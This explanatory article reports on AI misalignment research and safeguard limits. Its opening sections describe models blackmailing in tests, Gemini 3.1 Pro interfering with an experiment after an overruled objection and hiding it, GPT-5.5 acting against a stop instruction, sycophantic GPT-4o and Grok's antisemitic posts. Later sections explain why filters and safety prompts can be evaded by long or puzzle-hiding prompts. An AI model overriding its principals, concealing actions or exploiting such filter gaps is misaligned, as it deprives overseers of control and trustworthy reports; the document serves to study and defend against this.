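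Newer Claude models do much better on these tests because Anthropic changed their training. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models.

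Their experiments also suggest that safety instructions can help produce training data. They had a model respond to dilemmas with extra safety instructions in its system prompt, deleted those instructions from the records and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 22% to about 3%. Training on responses written without the extra instructions lowered it only to 15%, even though a filter had removed all the bad examples. The instructions had led the model to explain its values, and the training made some of that effect permanent.

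Other recent models still override the people they work for in some simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment and the project lead had made a final decision to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but almost always told the team.

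In a different scenario, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on a user's laptop. The user told it to stop taking actions, but in one run it later warned investors. Many people would sympathise with that choice, which shows that a model can break an instruction for reasons that look ethical as well as selfish. An operator therefore cannot rely on an instruction to make a model stop. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they developed the laboratory scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. The rates therefore show that the behaviour can recur, but not how common it is or which model is safest.

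### Two changes to live chatbots

A prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users within hours, so OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt before withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It published no figures on how well the edit worked. OpenAI still had to replace the model because the problem came from training. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new prompt could counteract the model's tendency to flatter but not remove it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to refine both its training methods and its system prompts.

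Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The update accidentally added a few lines of outdated instructions to those Grok received. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the instructions were active for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

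xAI tested parts of the instructions separately and blamed three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of them asked for hate speech. But when a discussion already contained extremist posts, matching its tone meant producing more of the same. xAI said that the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. A test on ordinary posts might have missed the problem, because the instructions did the most damage in combination with hateful text from users.

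This is xAI's account, and the three lines may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed too. xAI removed the outdated instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for dangerous lines, but this works only if the published prompt matches the instructions that reach the model. In this case, an error elsewhere in the software had changed those instructions.

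## What has been proved about the limits of filters and prompts

Experiments show how often a safeguard failed against the attacks that researchers tried, but not whether a better safeguard could have stopped them all. Several groups have studied that question with mathematical proofs, which can cover every filter or prompt of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built yet, but only where their assumptions hold.

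### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that read a prompt and decide whether the model may answer it. The filter's developer can send the model test prompts and learn from the answers, but the filter cannot access the model's weights when in use. The filter must also let nearly all harmless prompts through.

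Researchers have proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result holds for any definition of harm, as long as harmless prompts are varied and harmful ones are rare among all possible prompts.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver squares a number $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all, and each time keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. The solution is

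$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The creator knows a shortcut, because they made $n$ by multiplying two primes. For example, with $r=2$, $t=10$ and $n=7\times 11=77$, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides $2^{10}=1024$ by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, keeps the remainder 4 and calculates $2^4=16$. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from $n$. Cryptographers believe that the solver then has no faster method than squaring step by step, but they have not proved it.

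A model with enough time to solve such a puzzle can act on information that a faster filter cannot uncover before it has to decide. The proof therefore requires the model to have much more computing power than the filter. According to *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, if the model can take about $t$ steps in sequence, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant below 1. With $t=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the limit is 1,000 steps. A filter that takes 1% as many steps as the model would take 10,000, so the theorem would not cover it.

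Ball and colleagues also proved versions of this result for filters that may run longer than the model. In these versions, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses. These proofs need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they apply only to models that help malicious users get harmful answers.

### Filters that read answers or rewrite prompts

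Ball and colleagues proved a limit that applies even to filters that read the answer as well as the prompt. For every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the first model's harmless ones. The filter may run for longer than the model, and it counts as efficient unless its running time grows exponentially. The model can quickly create a puzzle that hides the harm in its answer and would take exponentially longer to solve.

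This theorem depends on an unusual definition of harm. Its measure of harm scores each answer by its eventual effects, and calculating the score may take far longer than the filter can run. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, notes that the measure depends only on the answer, while the filter also receives the prompt.

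Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A bank could easily detect an insulting reply, but it might take years to discover that a lending plan was unfair. They also choose the measure of harm to suit the model they construct for the proof. The proof therefore shows that some kinds of harm cannot be caught by any efficient filter, but it does not show that instructions for making weapons are among them.

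Ball and colleagues proved a third theorem, about filters that may rewrite a prompt before passing it on. If a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies which model wrote a text) can survive a certain class of edits, then harmful prompts can survive the same edits, again for a specially constructed model. The theorem doesn't cover filters that change the text more drastically. No known watermark survives every possible edit, and a filter that deleted the whole prompt would remove the harm.

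### Constructed models and deployed models

The theorems concern a new model constructed around an ordinary one. The new model behaves normally on almost all harmless prompts but has a hidden harmful mode. Marinov and Fitzgerald write that this does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the work more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology. The conference version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), has a more modest title and concludes that no external method will work "in the worst case".

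Ball and colleagues give two reasons why constructed models matter. One is that a regulator might want a single filter for every company's models without seeing their weights. One model that defeats the filter is enough to rule out a guarantee that it works for all of them. This argument is weaker for a developer that builds a classifier for its own model, because the developer controls that model's training.

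The other reason comes from the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that looked contrived have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Such cases justify caution, but they cannot show how likely a contrived weakness is to lead to a real attack, because people seldom remember the ones that never did. More direct evidence comes from a Quanta Magazine report that researchers inspired by the theorem later got past the filters of several commercial chatbots by exploiting the same gap in computing power. Those attacks worked on particular systems, and a stronger filter might have stopped them.

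Two of the methods that developers use fall at least partly outside the theorems:

- **Linear probes** read the protected model's activations, while the theorems concern filters without access to the model's internals. Access does not guarantee success, however. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes how someone could hide a behaviour in a model's weights so well that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time. A 2022 paper argues that this is possible for certain kinds of model.
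- **Self-evaluation** uses a judge as powerful as the model, so the theorem about fast prompt filters does not apply. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that inputs designed for the judge might still fool it, and that an equally powerful judge raises the same safety concerns as the model. The theorem about answers does cover a model that checks its own output, but only for harm that no efficient check could uncover.

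Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out prompt filters that are far weaker than the model. They don't settle whether a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could work, or prove that one with equal resources and full access would succeed. They therefore don't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability.

### Why a long prompt can overcome a safety prompt

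Prompts have theoretical limits too. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model still gives some probability, however small. They treat the model's probability for a text as a mixture of two components:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

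$P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the share of the bad component before the model has read anything. Text that is more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$ increases the bad component's share, by Bayes' theorem. After $n$ such sentences, the odds of bad behaviour are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5, the bad component's share is about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. The length that guarantees bad behaviour is

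$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the bad component's. Because of the logarithm, safety training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences when $\beta$ is 5. Showing the best of 64 answers adds less than one.

A safety prompt works in the opposite direction, as evidence for the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues proved, under some further assumptions, that it only lengthens the text an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. With their estimates for Llama 2, a ten-sentence safety prompt adds about 20 sentences to the length at which an attack is guaranteed to work, though shorter attacks may also work. In their experiment, the default safety prompt delayed bad behaviour by only about one sentence.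 The model's own refusals are also evidence for the well-behaved component, so an attacker may need more text in a conversation than in a single message.

#### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends heavily on the mixture assumption. It does not apply, for example, to a model that gives a harmful answer at random once in 1,000 times, whatever the prompt. Harmful answers keep some probability in this model, but no prompt can make them more likely. The chance of $n$ harmful answers in a row is $0.001^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the model cannot contain a component that always behaves badly and has a fixed share $\alpha$, as the proof requires.

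Real models may not respond to prompts in the way the proof requires. The proof assumes that the bad component stays bad on average after any text. A model that can disregard part of a prompt, or return to good behaviour after a bad passage, may not meet this condition. The proof requires much more than a positive probability of bad output. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so if that were enough, no language model could be safe against all prompts.

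Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They could not separate a real model into two components, so they used a version fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. The safety-trained model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. They estimated that $\beta$ was five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the pre-trained one. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

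The theorem also covers only the next sentence a model writes, and applies only to models that run without adjustments to their weights or activations. A system that limits prompt length or screens the answers could still prevent the harm.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combined this argument with the one about filters. They argue that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and that filters with limited computing power may not catch all those that remain. In their tests, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. This is weak evidence for a permanent limit, because they identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may be scoring errors.

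### Rules that no filter can apply perfectly

Some rules are impossible for any filter to enforce perfectly, even with unlimited computing time. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) considered a model that can write any finite text. They proved that a filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some program always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks the rule.

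A rule is decidable if an algorithm can correctly determine whether any given text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but the rule "Never write a program that would delete a customer's records" is undecidable if it applies to all possible programs. A program might run for years before deleting anything, and no general method can predict whether it ever will. Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

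A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as the operator likes. However, no single method can find such a filter in every case.

Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible answers is finite. A complete list of forbidden answers would therefore be a perfect filter in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could write the list. Amer and colleagues do not establish how much computing a perfect filter would need, but cite Ball and colleagues' work as relevant.

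They recommend that a rule about the meaning or effects of text state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attack it covers. A law requiring that a model never produce harmful advice would demand something no output filter can guarantee.

### What a guarantee has to assume

A filter can give a guarantee if its rule is precise enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program checked every answer for a fixed list of secret values before the user saw it. None leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The check did not rely on the model to keep the secrets, but it protects only the values on the list, and only in the form listed.

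Operators can also control what a model does rather than what it writes. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. A bank could use such a monitor to guarantee that its assistant never transfers money without approval, provided that every transfer passes through the monitor. This would not guarantee that the assistant never persuades a customer to make a bad transfer.

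Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that needs no definition of harm. It assumes instead that the operator has several models and that some of them, though nobody knows which, are safe. The operator chooses the number $s$ of models to treat as safe and a maximum number of attempts $R$. The software then does the following:

1. It picks a model at random and has it write an answer.
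2. It calculates how likely each model was to write exactly that answer.
3. It divides the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

The table gives an invented example with three models and $s=2$.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
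|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that all three might write | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 86% |
| One that only model C is likely to write | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1% |

Kalai and colleagues proved that, for a system that combines several models, the chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. Suppose the system has three models, $s$ is 2 and $R$ is 10. If two of the models each give a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in a million times, the system does so at most once in 100,000 times, even if the third model is malicious.

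The drawback is that the system may abstain. If each of $R$ attempts succeeds with probability $Z$, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. With ten attempts, that is about 3% if $Z$ is 0.3, but 99% if $Z$ is 0.001. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because they word their answers differently. The method also needs every model's token probabilities, and it does not cover harm that builds up over several exchanges. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying and excluding models unsafe for a particular task.

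Consensus sampling protects better against a hidden fault in one model, like those in Ball and colleagues' proofs, than against an attack that works on many models at once. If one prompt makes all the models unsafe, the guarantee still holds but gives no useful protection, because even the safest model is likely to give a harmful answer.
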